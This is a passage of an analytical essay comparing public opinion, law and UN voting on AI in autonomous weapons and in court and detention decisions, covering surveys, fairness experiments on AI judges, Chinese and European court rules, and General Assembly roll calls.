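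People also use scales differently. Some avoid the ends, and some tend to agree with whatever they read. Taiwanese respondents averaged 5.31 for the statement that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and 5.48 for the statement that military force is never justified. Few people can believe both unless they take "force" to mean aggression. Germans also leaned towards agreeing with both statements, but less strongly, averaging 4.60 and 5.03. If Taiwanese respondents are more inclined to agree in general, their 5.71 for the rule about machines overstates their conviction, and the real gap with Germany is larger.

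Statisticians can test whether people with the same attitude give the same score in different countries. Jungherr and colleagues ran this test on ratings of the six military uses. The ratings failed when treated as a single scale and only just passed when the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses. They report no such test for the three statements against autonomous weapons, so comparing national averages on those statements is risky, and a gap of 0.2 is weak evidence of a real difference. The safer conclusion is that agreement was well above the middle of the scale everywhere, including in China.

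Chinese respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly, but it is hard to know how fear would have changed their answers. A person nervous about criticising the army would probably call its weapons appropriate. But agreeing that humans must stay in control is also safe, since the country's highest court tells judges the same about AI. Respondents could avoid the subject by choosing "cannot assess", but only 6.6% in China did so for all six uses, compared with 28.5% in France. The Chinese respondents may have been confident in their views, or they may have thought that having no opinion about the army would look odd.

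A list experiment would help researchers measure agreement with a sensitive statement. The researcher gives half of the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the army should never let a machine decide to kill". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which individuals agree with the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of respondents who agree with it.

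### Agreeing with the rule and accepting the weapon

Spanish respondents gave an average rating of 6.09 to the rule that machines should never decide about life and death, and 4.87 to a weapon that appears to break it. The same pattern appeared in eight of the nine countries, though it was weaker in some. There are better explanations for this than hypocrisy.

The survey described a defence system that destroys "enemy units". A respondent might picture a gun shooting down missiles, like the Phalanx, or a battery firing at unmanned drones, and see no decision about anyone's life. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that describing an attacking weapon would probably have produced a stronger link with moral opposition. The wording of the two questions also differs, since the rule forbids killing without human *control* while the system works without human *intervention*. A respondent who thinks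 an officer controls a system by deciding when to switch it on can consistently accept both. This is close to the position Türkiye put on record in Geneva, and it would still allow AI a good deal of authority.

The published averages probably overstate how acceptable people find the defence system, especially in France, because some of the strongest objectors may not have rated it. In France, 904 people gave an opinion on the rule, but only 674 rated the system. Across all nine countries, people with stronger moral opposition were more likely to leave all six uses unrated.

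People's views of AI in general seem to influence the ratings most. Jungherr and colleagues compared people who were alike in age, education and other attitudes. Those who were one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) higher in expected benefits from AI rated the autonomous defence system 0.74 points higher. Those who were one standard deviation higher in moral opposition to autonomous weapons rated it only 0.17 points lower. For the six uses together, moral opposition made almost no difference. People apparently hold the principle sincerely, but it affects their ratings of fewer uses than their feelings about chatbots and other everyday AI do.

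Chinese respondents rated the defence system 0.83 points higher than Germans did, but they also expected more good from AI, by about a point. If the link between such hopes and the ratings is the same between countries as between individuals, the difference in hopes would account for roughly 0.5 of the 0.83 points. Taiwanese respondents, who were almost as hopeful about AI as the Chinese, rated the system highest of all. Much of the apparent political difference may therefore reflect optimism about technology rather than less concern for human control. The survey was conducted only once, though, so it cannot show that the optimism comes first.

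Contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more favourable to its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents fear the technology because it is powerful and want their own country to have it before an enemy does.

### What changes people's minds

American polling supports that suggestion. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security. In the survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflict and 39% supported it. Opinion shifted towards development when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them. If people everywhere react this way, they could favour a world without such weapons and still back their own government's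 programme. The Ipsos question did not mention rivals or military benefits, which probably helped to produce its large majorities.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka described a UN-backed operation against insurgents to 999 US citizens. The commander could send a drone that a person operates remotely or one that chooses its own targets, and participants said which they preferred. To see what affected this preference, the researchers gave different groups one of five versions of the story, which varied in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and whether officers accepted responsibility for civilian deaths. In a follow-up survey, they examined how sensitive the same people were to violations of human dignity.

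Respondents were strongly averse to the autonomous drone when they were given no reassurance about errors. Even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target moved opinion rapidly and significantly in the drone's favour. Telling people that officers would be responsible had no detectable effect, which counts against Sparrow's argument as an explanation of why the public objects. There was only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

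Two thirds of opponents told Ipsos that machines should not be allowed to kill, yet many Americans in the experiment chose the machine if it made slightly fewer mistakes. This does not prove that the moral reason is just a respectable way of expressing a fear of malfunction, though that may be true for many people. Both drones killed, and participants had to say which they preferred. Someone who objects to machines killing, but thinks sparing bystanders can outweigh that objection, would choose the more accurate drone without giving up the objection. Ipsos did not offer that view as an answer. The experiment does show that few participants can have treated the rule against machines killing as absolute, because their answers shifted so easily.

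It also left open whether only Americans reason like this. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, now including Anja Dahlmann, ran a similar experiment in Brazil, Germany, China and the United States. They varied the information about targeting risks and told some participants that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's short summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the risks and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. The summary gives the direction of these results but not their size.

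People in different countries seem to share a fear that a machine will kill the wrong people, and this fear requires no theory of rights. Their similar response to risk fits neither the idea that liberal societies object while autocracies are indifferent nor the idea that each culture objects for its own reasons. But the fear depends on weapons making mistakes, so more accurate weapons should weaken it in both Germany and China.

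Higher support in China is harder to interpret. It agrees with the 2026 survey, but in the 2018 Ipsos poll Chinese respondents were more opposed than Americans. The questions, years and samples all differ. *Mind over Metal* also has no Taiwanese participants, so it cannot help separate the effects of living under the Communist Party from those of anything China and Taiwan have in common.

### Whose conscience counts

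How firmly the public objects also matters in law. In 1899 Fyodor Martens, a lawyer representing Russia at a peace conference in The Hague, proposed some wording for cases that the laws of war did not cover. States have repeated this Martens Clause in later treaties. The version in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners use it to argue that autonomous weapons are already illegal:

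1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
2. Where treaties are silent, it is illegal to use a weapon that the public conscience condemns.
3. Polls show that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons.
4. Using them is therefore illegal.

Lawyers disagree about premise 2. Some think the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself, while others treat it as guidance for interpreting rules that states have already accepted. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice cited the clause as an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but could not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every circumstance.

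Premise 3 raises the question of whose conscience counts. The Ipsos average weights every country equally, so ten million Hungarians count as much as more than 1.3 billion Indians. Weighting the 2018 results by population lowers opposition from 61% to roughly 52%, mainly because of India. That is a thin majority on which to declare a weapon illegal, and the Indian figure comes from an unusually affluent part of the population.

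A conscience should also be more stable than an opinion that moves 16 points in two years or reverses when the error rate falls. The strongest support for premise 3 is that people in all nine countries Jungherr and colleagues surveyed clearly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. But this rule doesn't define "control", and many of the same people accepted a defence system that acts without human intervention. The public conscience may therefore condemn weapons that nobody controls, but not all weapons that select their own targets.

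The Martens clause does not require the public to have elected its government, and Martens himself served a tsar whose subjects had no parliament. A state that accepts the clause admits that what people find intolerable may limit its choice of weapons, even if it thinks they have no right to choose their rulers. But a government that controls which polls are published and which opinions are safe to express can largely control what the public conscience appears to be.

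## AI that judges and imprisons: public attitudes, law and practice

Nobody seems to have polled people in two dozen countries on whether a machine may imprison someone, as pollsters have on autonomous weapons. Most of what researchers know about attitudes therefore comes from experiments, most of them American. The law is easier to compare because courts and parliaments in very different countries have written down what AI may do to a defendant.

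### How fair an AI judge seems

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,710 Americans. Some read a story in which John Smith, who is 25 and has been out of work for a year, robs a bank and waves a gun at the teller, who has a heart attack and dies. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and asks for leniency because he never meant to hurt her, but he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years. Others read that John failed to get bail on a drugs charge, or a refund for a $2,500 camera.

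Each participant also learned whether a human or an algorithm had made the decision, whether there had been a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to describe. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the study's published estimates.

| Decision against John | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
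|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| No bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Maximum prison sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

People rated the human fairer in every story. The gap was widest for the prison sentence, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. The algorithm that sends John to prison scored above 4, the middle of the scale, so on average these Americans leaned slightly towards calling it fair.

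That differs considerably from the view that AI must never imprison anyone, but it doesn't refute it. In the bail story, for example, the state already used the algorithm to make such decisions, and a reader could call the procedure fair while wishing the state had never adopted it. The ratings may also reflect what readers thought John deserved. Readers judged the refusal of a refund most harshly, and in that story he had done nothing wrong.

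Chen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 5,086 Americans, using only the bail story. Participants rated the human judge 0.58 points higher than the algorithm. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.29 points and clear reasoning by about 0.30, but both helped the human judge about as much as the algorithm. An algorithm that gave the defendant a hearing still scored lower than a judge who gave him none (4.30 against 4.59).

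So the remedies close the gap only when the algorithm's court adopts them and the human judge's court does not. If the two effects simply add up, an algorithm that offers John a hearing and clear reasoning scores about 4.4, roughly the same as a judge who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in a court so overloaded that its judges decide bail from the file without a hearing, but it is no reason to replace a judge who has time to hear defendants.

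Greater accuracy might narrow the gap more. Chen and colleagues found that people's beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether John had his say or whether anyone understood him. In the American drone experiment, opinion likewise moved quickly towards the machine once it made fewer mistakes. But the court experiment never varied accuracy. Participants read that both the judge and the algorithm were very accurate, and many apparently didn't believe it of the algorithm. Some may have doubted its accuracy because they already disliked the idea of an algorithm deciding, in which case proving it accurate would change fewer minds than the analysis suggests.

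In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in law, war, medicine and driving, even when the decisions turned out well. They traced the aversion to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

Explanations seem to work better outside the courts. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 Germans about an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a child's nursery place and a university application. Reasons that dealt with the applicant's own case raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them. None of these decisions involved prison, and explanations may help less there because a prisoner still has to serve the sentence, whereas a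 parent refused a nursery place can try another nursery.

### A judge's signature

Courts can also close the fairness gap by letting a human judge make the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, some of whom read about a judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. This removed the gap, even when the judge gave the case only minimal scrutiny. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate.

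This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes public opinion will keep AI from imprisoning people. It suggests that many people want a human in the procedure but pay little attention to what the human does, so a government could satisfy them with a judge who signs everything without reading it.

The signature closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Another American experiment, by Kim and Peng (2024), found a general aversion to AI judges, though racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research that describes their work, also cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found the use of automated risk scores in parole decisions unacceptable and 42% found it acceptable.

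Distrust of judges could explain both findings about minorities, even though they seem to contradict each other. Someone who expects a judge to treat him badly, like the poor defendant with the corrupt judge, loses less when a machine replaces the judge and gains less when the judge checks the machine. If so, a small gap in how people in a country rate human and AI judges would be hard to interpret, because they might trust machines or might only distrust their courts.

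### Attitudes in China

There is much less evidence from China. Chen, who also worked on both court experiments, and the legal scholar Zhiyu Li surveyed about 1,000 Chinese internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. According to Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, they found that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle. But they asked about court technology as a whole, and people who like filing lawsuits by phone may not want a machine to send them to prison. Fu and Liu (2025), in *Who Prefers AI to Humans?*, surveyed 1,042 urban Chinese about AI and human evaluation, but only for credit.

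There appears to be no experiment in which Chinese and American readers consider the same defendant's case. Jungherr and colleagues found Chinese respondents much more hopeful about AI than Germans, so they might mind an AI judge less. This guess could easily be wrong, because people's hopes for AI in general may have little to do with how they feel about AI imposing prison sentences.

A better study would translate the John Smith stories for readers in China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States, and perhaps in a Gulf monarchy, where there is almost no evidence at present. It would have to ask about trust in human judges, a delicate question for people living under the Communist Party. It would also have to ask why people think it is wrong for an AI to sentence someone, since the American experiments offered accuracy, thoroughness, understanding and voice as explanations, but not God, rank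 or who commands the courts.

### Whom the rules protect

China's Supreme People's Court issued one of the most categorical bans on AI judges anywhere in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The ban could have many purposes, but the rest of the document makes its purpose clearer.

Article 5, which contains the ban, also allows courts to use AI output as a reference in "judicial supervision and management", so a judge's superiors may use AI to check on the judge. Under Article 8, AI is meant to make rulings more uniform and "safeguard judicial authority". Article 7 requires "the Core Socialist Values" at every stage of development and use, and Article 10 supports software that issues a warning when a judgment deviates from the norm. Defendants get some protection from Article 4, which requires AI free of discrimination and help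 for people in difficulty. Article 5 also lets users refuse AI assistance, but it doesn't make clear whether a defendant is a user.

Chinese judges have since given reasons that EU officials could also give. In September 2025, Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court said that humans must make final decisions and mentioned bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks, according to Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025). The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility and warned that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The party-state's reasons therefore go beyond command and discipline, at least in public.

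The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk because they could affect democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial. The preamble says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The binding articles are less absolute. They require records, testing and human oversight by people who know about automation bias, and they give those affected a right to have the system's role explained.

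Most of these duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers had planned for them to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A narrower ban, which has applied since February 2025, forbids using AI to predict solely from a person's profile or personality traits that they will commit a crime.

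Brazil has gone further on this point. A March 2025 resolution of its National Council of Justice bars courts from using AI systems whose results no human can review, and from basing decisions on AI predictions of crime or reoffending drawn from a person's character or behaviour. The second rule would exclude much of what American courts do with risk scores. Brazil has a strong incentive to automate, with about eighty million cases pending. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares Brazil's courts with those of China and the United States, and treats a court's core work separately from its management and its dealings with the public. The distinction is useful here because software that sorts files does not threaten anyone's liberty.

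The leading US case came from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sent Loomis to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that using the rating had not violated due process.

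The court did bar judges from using a score "to determine whether an offender is incarcerated" or to decide how long the sentence should be, and it required that they receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses. It cited the defendant's right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. The judge in Loomis's own case said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and this settled the matter, although nobody could check it. *State v. Loomis* thus permits decision support more than it bans AI authority, on the understanding that judges really do decide.

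A rule against AI judgments can also protect judges. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court in India told its district courts never to use AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, because the judge is fully responsible for a judgment. The rule benefits defendants, but it concerns the judge's duties. This makes it closer to the Chinese wording than to the European wording, although Kerala's judges do not answer to a political party.

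There is less evidence from the Gulf. In 2023 the commercial courts of Dubai's financial centre issued guidance asking lawyers to disclose early any use of AI-generated material. These courts hear civil disputes, largely in English and under rules modelled on common law, so their guidance is very weak evidence of how the government of a Gulf monarchy views the use of AI in decisions to imprison people.

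In 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts that base human oversight of judicial AI on human rights. China is a member of UNESCO, and its courts could profess agreement with the guidelines without changing their practice.

### The same words in different courts

Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that such agreement is mostly an illusion because the same words mean different things in different countries. They compared court policies, cases and legal writing from China with those from the United States, Britain and Australia. They write that in the common law countries, a system is reliable if it gets the individual case right, and the parties test it by challenging it. In China, a reliable system performs well across all cases under central supervision. Bias is seen as a threat to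 a person's rights in the common law countries and to social harmony in China.

Their best example is transparency. An American defendant wants to see how the program reached its score so that he can dispute it. Article 6 of the Chinese document requires AI systems to be open to examination by "relevant authoritative entities", and Lim and Akdemir's reading is that Chinese transparency makes a court's work visible to its supervisors. A system could be transparent in that sense and completely opaque to the man it helps to convict. (Loomis, to be fair, did not get to see the formula either.)

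Some of this contrast may come from legal procedure rather than China's regime. In common law trials the parties contest the evidence and the judge mostly referees, while in China, as in much of continental Europe, the judge takes a more active part. Lim and Akdemir reply to this objection that the illusion is easiest to expose where the differences are largest. That suits their purpose, but testing whether liberal democracy makes the difference requires a country with Chinese-style procedure and free elections, and Taiwan comes close. Its judicial authorities planned in 2023 to test a program that would draft judgments in drunk-driving and fraud cases, but postponed the test after criticism.

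Even so, the rules count against a simple version of the claim that opposition depends on political culture, since China, a one-party state, bans AI judges in stronger terms than *State v. Loomis* does. The rules fit convergence better because they are similar but rest on different grounds. The evidence is limited because it covers essentially one autocracy. Lawyers also read one another's documents, so China's references to bias and transparency may show only that officials everywhere learn the current terms.

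### Chinese judges and their software

The ban's effect depends on how judges use AI in practice. In 2022 the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre reported that AI had a role in every verdict in China, according to the journalist Stephen Chen in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*. The system recommends laws, drafts documents and corrects what it classifies as human errors in verdicts. It also has access to police and prosecutors' databases.

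The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes how the deviation warnings work. The software compares a judge's draft judgment with earlier rulings and administrative guidelines. If the draft differs too much, the software issues an alert, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before going on. Court officials often decide which past cases count as similar. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province called the drafting platform "multiple-choice justice".

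American federal judges must also give reasons when they depart from the sentencing guidelines, so having to explain a departure is not sinister in itself. But they give their reasons in open court, where the defendant hears them and can use them in an appeal. A Chinese judge who departs from the software's suggestion must explain himself to the people who run his court and influence his career, and he can avoid this by accepting the suggestion.

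The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes fieldwork in which prosecutors, too, found it very hard to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it, even where the facts called for it. The same research, in the *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, reports that the system restricts the right to a proper defence, but also that it appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent. Defendants who would otherwise have faced an erratic or corrupt court may therefore be better off.

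This helps to explain why an autocracy with little to fear from automated courts still keeps its human judges. It can use both judges and software. Software that flags unusual judgments lets the leadership see how a distant judge uses his discretion, and the judge can still take the blame. The strategic explanation predicts roughly this pattern, in which the state automates where doing so strengthens its hold on the courts. But people in the system may also believe in automation. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on Chinese courts from 2013 to 2022, argues that Marxist-Leninist ideas about law made judges and officials receptive to automation, because they expected technology to turn the administration of justice into a real science.

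Heavy workloads also give judges a strong reason to read AI-written drafts quickly. In Shenzhen, where courts have used a system based on large language models since 2024, judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). That is about three every working day. Many must have been small civil matters, and the software may leave judges more time for the difficult ones. But it covers 85 procedures, including some in criminal litigation, and dozens more cities are to adopt it.

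The law offers little further protection. The University of Oxford's *China AI Justice Atlas* lists no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory or systematic training for its users. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a second opinion, on disputes involving AI, in which it promises to protect people's right to know and to choose in automated decisions (Chinese text in a 2026 reprint by the legal publisher Mondaq). The opinion mostly concerns companies and their customers rather than the state. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) argues more broadly that China's AI laws put real duties on companies but do not restrict state power.

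### Detention without a judge

Court rules don't protect people whom the state locks up without going to court. The worst known example is Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the government has detained a very large number of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to flag people as suspicious.

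Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform in 2019 and found that it drew officers' attention to people who used unusual amounts of electricity or avoided the front door. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials detained about two thirds of them, sending 15,683 to camps that the government called "education and training" and putting another 706 in criminal detention.

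Formally, this was not AI authority, because officials questioned people and decided what to do with them. The third who stayed out of detention might be evidence that officials used their judgement, though some may just have been hard to find. Under another leaked bulletin, officials had to send people for "training" if they could not rule out suspicion. An instruction like that puts the burden of proof on the person flagged, and an officer who releases that person takes a risk that detaining them would avoid. The platform also seems to have relied largely on simple "if this, then that" rules, so imprisoning people on a machine's suggestion did not require more advanced AI.

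Democracies also detain people without a criminal trial, especially migrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests people for deportation, has used risk assessment software since about 2013. The software scored how likely a person was to flee or endanger the public and recommended detention or release, but an officer made the decision. In 2017 ICE changed the software so that it no longer recommended release. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued ICE, said the agency's New York office released about 47% of people rated low-risk before the change and 3% after it.

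Humans still made the decision here. Senior officials made a single decision about everybody, and the software presented it to each officer as if it were an assessment of the person in front of him. Each officer could still in principle have released someone. The two systems are not morally comparable, since one served a campaign against a whole people and the other a harsh immigration policy, but they shared a weakness in that officials found it much easier to follow the software than to contradict it.

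### When approval is only nominal

Prison staff in Catalonia are a real counterpart to the bail judge who nearly always follows her risk score. Since 2009 they have used a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and its estimates affect leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the program in only 3.2% of cases. As with the judge, that figure alone doesn't show that staff deferred to the program.

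American evidence shows that judges do not always defer to algorithms. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, found that its effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions has been modest or nonexistent. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail and to give a reason if they refused lenient bail terms to a defendant who was not high-risk. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, found that judges followed the recommendations somewhat more at first, then returned to their old habits.

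Judges in both Kentucky and China had to explain disagreements with the tool, yet the Chinese research describes anchoring and conformity, while the Kentucky judges disregarded the tool. A likely reason is that Kentucky elects its judges, so no superior can hold a brief note in the file against them. If so, the most important factor is how much a person risks by disagreeing with the tool. The ICE officer, who works in a hierarchy under a policy set from above, is closer in this respect to the Jiangsu judge than to the Kentucky one. Regime type matters because autocracies put more of their judges in that position, but a democracy can do the same to anyone it employs.

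Regime type makes a clearer difference after a decision has been made. In 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop its blanket detentions and consider each person individually. The lawyers could bring that case because they had obtained the agency's figures through freedom of information law. Nobody in Xinjiang could sue over being flagged, and the platform's figures became known abroad only through a leak. Courts don't always provide a remedy, and Loomis lost his challenge, but they give people a way to prove that human approval had become a formality.

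Whether such a formal sign-off defeats a rule requiring a human decision depends on the rule's purpose. The European and Brazilian rules require a human to decide so that the defendant gets a fair hearing. A judge who signs whatever the software drafts defeats that purpose, even if he formally complies. If the rule is instead meant to give the state someone to hold responsible, the same judge has arguably complied, because his superiors can still punish him for a bad sentence. But the Cologne fieldwork casts doubt on whether he can be held responsible in practice. When an AI-recommended sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor, judge and developer can each blame the program or one another, and the system's complexity makes it hard to tell who is right.

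## How governments vote on autonomous weapons, and whether regime type predicts it

Governments take positions on autonomous weapons in front of other governments, whereas they answer to few people abroad for the software they use in their own courts. The UN General Assembly records most of the votes on these weapons by country. If opposition to AI making life-and-death decisions depended on liberal democratic values, democracies should vote for rules on autonomous weapons and autocracies against them.

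In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. These five governments differ widely in their respect for liberal values, so that plainly doesn't explain their opposition.

### Four votes in New York

Austria brought the first resolution on the subject to the Assembly in 2023, and similar ones have followed every autumn. The table shows the final votes from 2023 to 2025 and the committee vote of October 2026, which normally comes some weeks before the final vote.

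| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| December 2024 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Ukraine |
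| December 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| October 2026 | 163 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia |

The names for 2023 come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and those for 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's roll call. The later names are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The 2023 total is low mostly because of absences. According to the UN General Assembly's record, 26 members did not vote, and the same resolution had won 164 votes in committee seven weeks earlier.

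The Assembly asked for more each year. In 2023 it requested only a report on states' views. In 2024 it set up informal consultations, in 2025 it urged the members of the weapons convention in Geneva to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 it called for negotiations. Support barely fell as the demands grew, which suggests either that most governments really want rules or that voting for them still has very few consequences.

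The United States is the most useful case for testing what drives a vote, because it voted for the resolution in 2024 and against the next one. The administration had changed, but the country had the same constitution and the world's most expensive armed forces in both years, so neither regime type nor military strength can explain the switch. The United States also went from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. Its delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This is an objection to international control, which a government can hold whatever its view of autonomous weapons.

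Other states also changed their votes. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and was not listed as opposing or abstaining in 2025. Mali opposed the first resolution and Niger abstained on it, but both voted for the second a year later. Burundi, which is not generally regarded as a developer of autonomous weapons, went from yes to no in 2025. Only Russia and Belarus have opposed every resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia have abstained every time.

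### Free and unfree governments

Freedom House, an American organisation, rates every country each year as Free, Partly Free or Not Free based on its political rights and civil liberties. The ratings are a reasonable stand-in for liberal democracy, although they also reflect the organisation's own judgement. The next table combines the 2025 ratings, which cover events in 2024, with the full roll call of December 2024.

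| Rating | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Share for, among those voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 93% |
| Partly Free | 46 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 94% |
| Not Free | 45 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 83% |

More than four fifths of the unfree governments that voted supported the resolution, among them Cuba, Eritrea, Qatar, Viet Nam and Zimbabwe. Free governments supported it more often, but the two groups would have been level if five of the nine unfree states that withheld support had voted yes. Every vote against in 2024 came from an unfree state, but two free states also voted against a year later, so the 2024 pattern is weak evidence for the dependence claim.

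Fear of a neighbour probably explains some of the abstentions by free states, but it doesn't predict them reliably. Six free states abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania all border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and the sixth was Israel. A government that expects an invasion has a reason to keep any weapon that might stop one. But Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any of them, voted yes, and so did Georgia, which Russia invaded in 2008.

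### Military power

In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), Ondřej Rosendorf, who later worked on the drone experiments, drew on the study of military innovation to treat preventive arms control as a response to an anticipated weapon. On this view, a government that expects a new weapon can try to build it or try to stop everyone from having it, and a ban should appeal more to governments that cannot build it.

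The roll call allows a rough comparison between the largest military spenders and other states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the fifteen largest spenders in 2024 were the United States, China, Russia, Germany, India, Britain, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, France, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Poland, Italy and Australia. Seven of them (47%) voted against the 2024 resolution or abstained, compared with eleven of the other 169 states that voted (about 7%). This gap is much wider than the one between free and unfree governments.

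Combining the two characteristics gives a more interesting result. The table shows how many states in each group voted for the 2024 resolution.

| | Free | Partly Free or Not Free |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen largest military spenders | 8 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| All other states that voted | 67 of 71 (94%) | 91 of 98 (93%) |

Regime type made practically no difference to how weaker states voted. It seemed to matter a great deal among the strongest, since none of China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine voted yes. One could conclude that liberal values restrain the countries that would otherwise be most tempted by these weapons.

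But fifteen countries are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the pattern weakened within a year. In 2025 the United States and Israel voted no and Poland abstained, while India and Ukraine were no longer listed among the countries withholding support. Ukraine is also a poor example of an illiberal state ignoring a moral objection, because it was fighting for survival against a much larger army. Alliances might also explain the 2024 pattern, since seven of the eight strong democracies that voted yes were allies of the eighth, the United States. But when the United States switched to no, none of the seven voted no or abstained.

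Arms exports predict votes less well than spending does. Seven of SIPRI's ten largest arms exporters for 2020 to 2024 voted yes in 2024: the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Britain, Spain and South Korea. Russia, China and Israel did not. A strategic explanation based only on arms sales would have got most of these votes wrong. A defender of that explanation would say that the vote had too few consequences to reveal anything, and that exporters would show their real preferences once a binding treaty was proposed.

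### The week in Geneva

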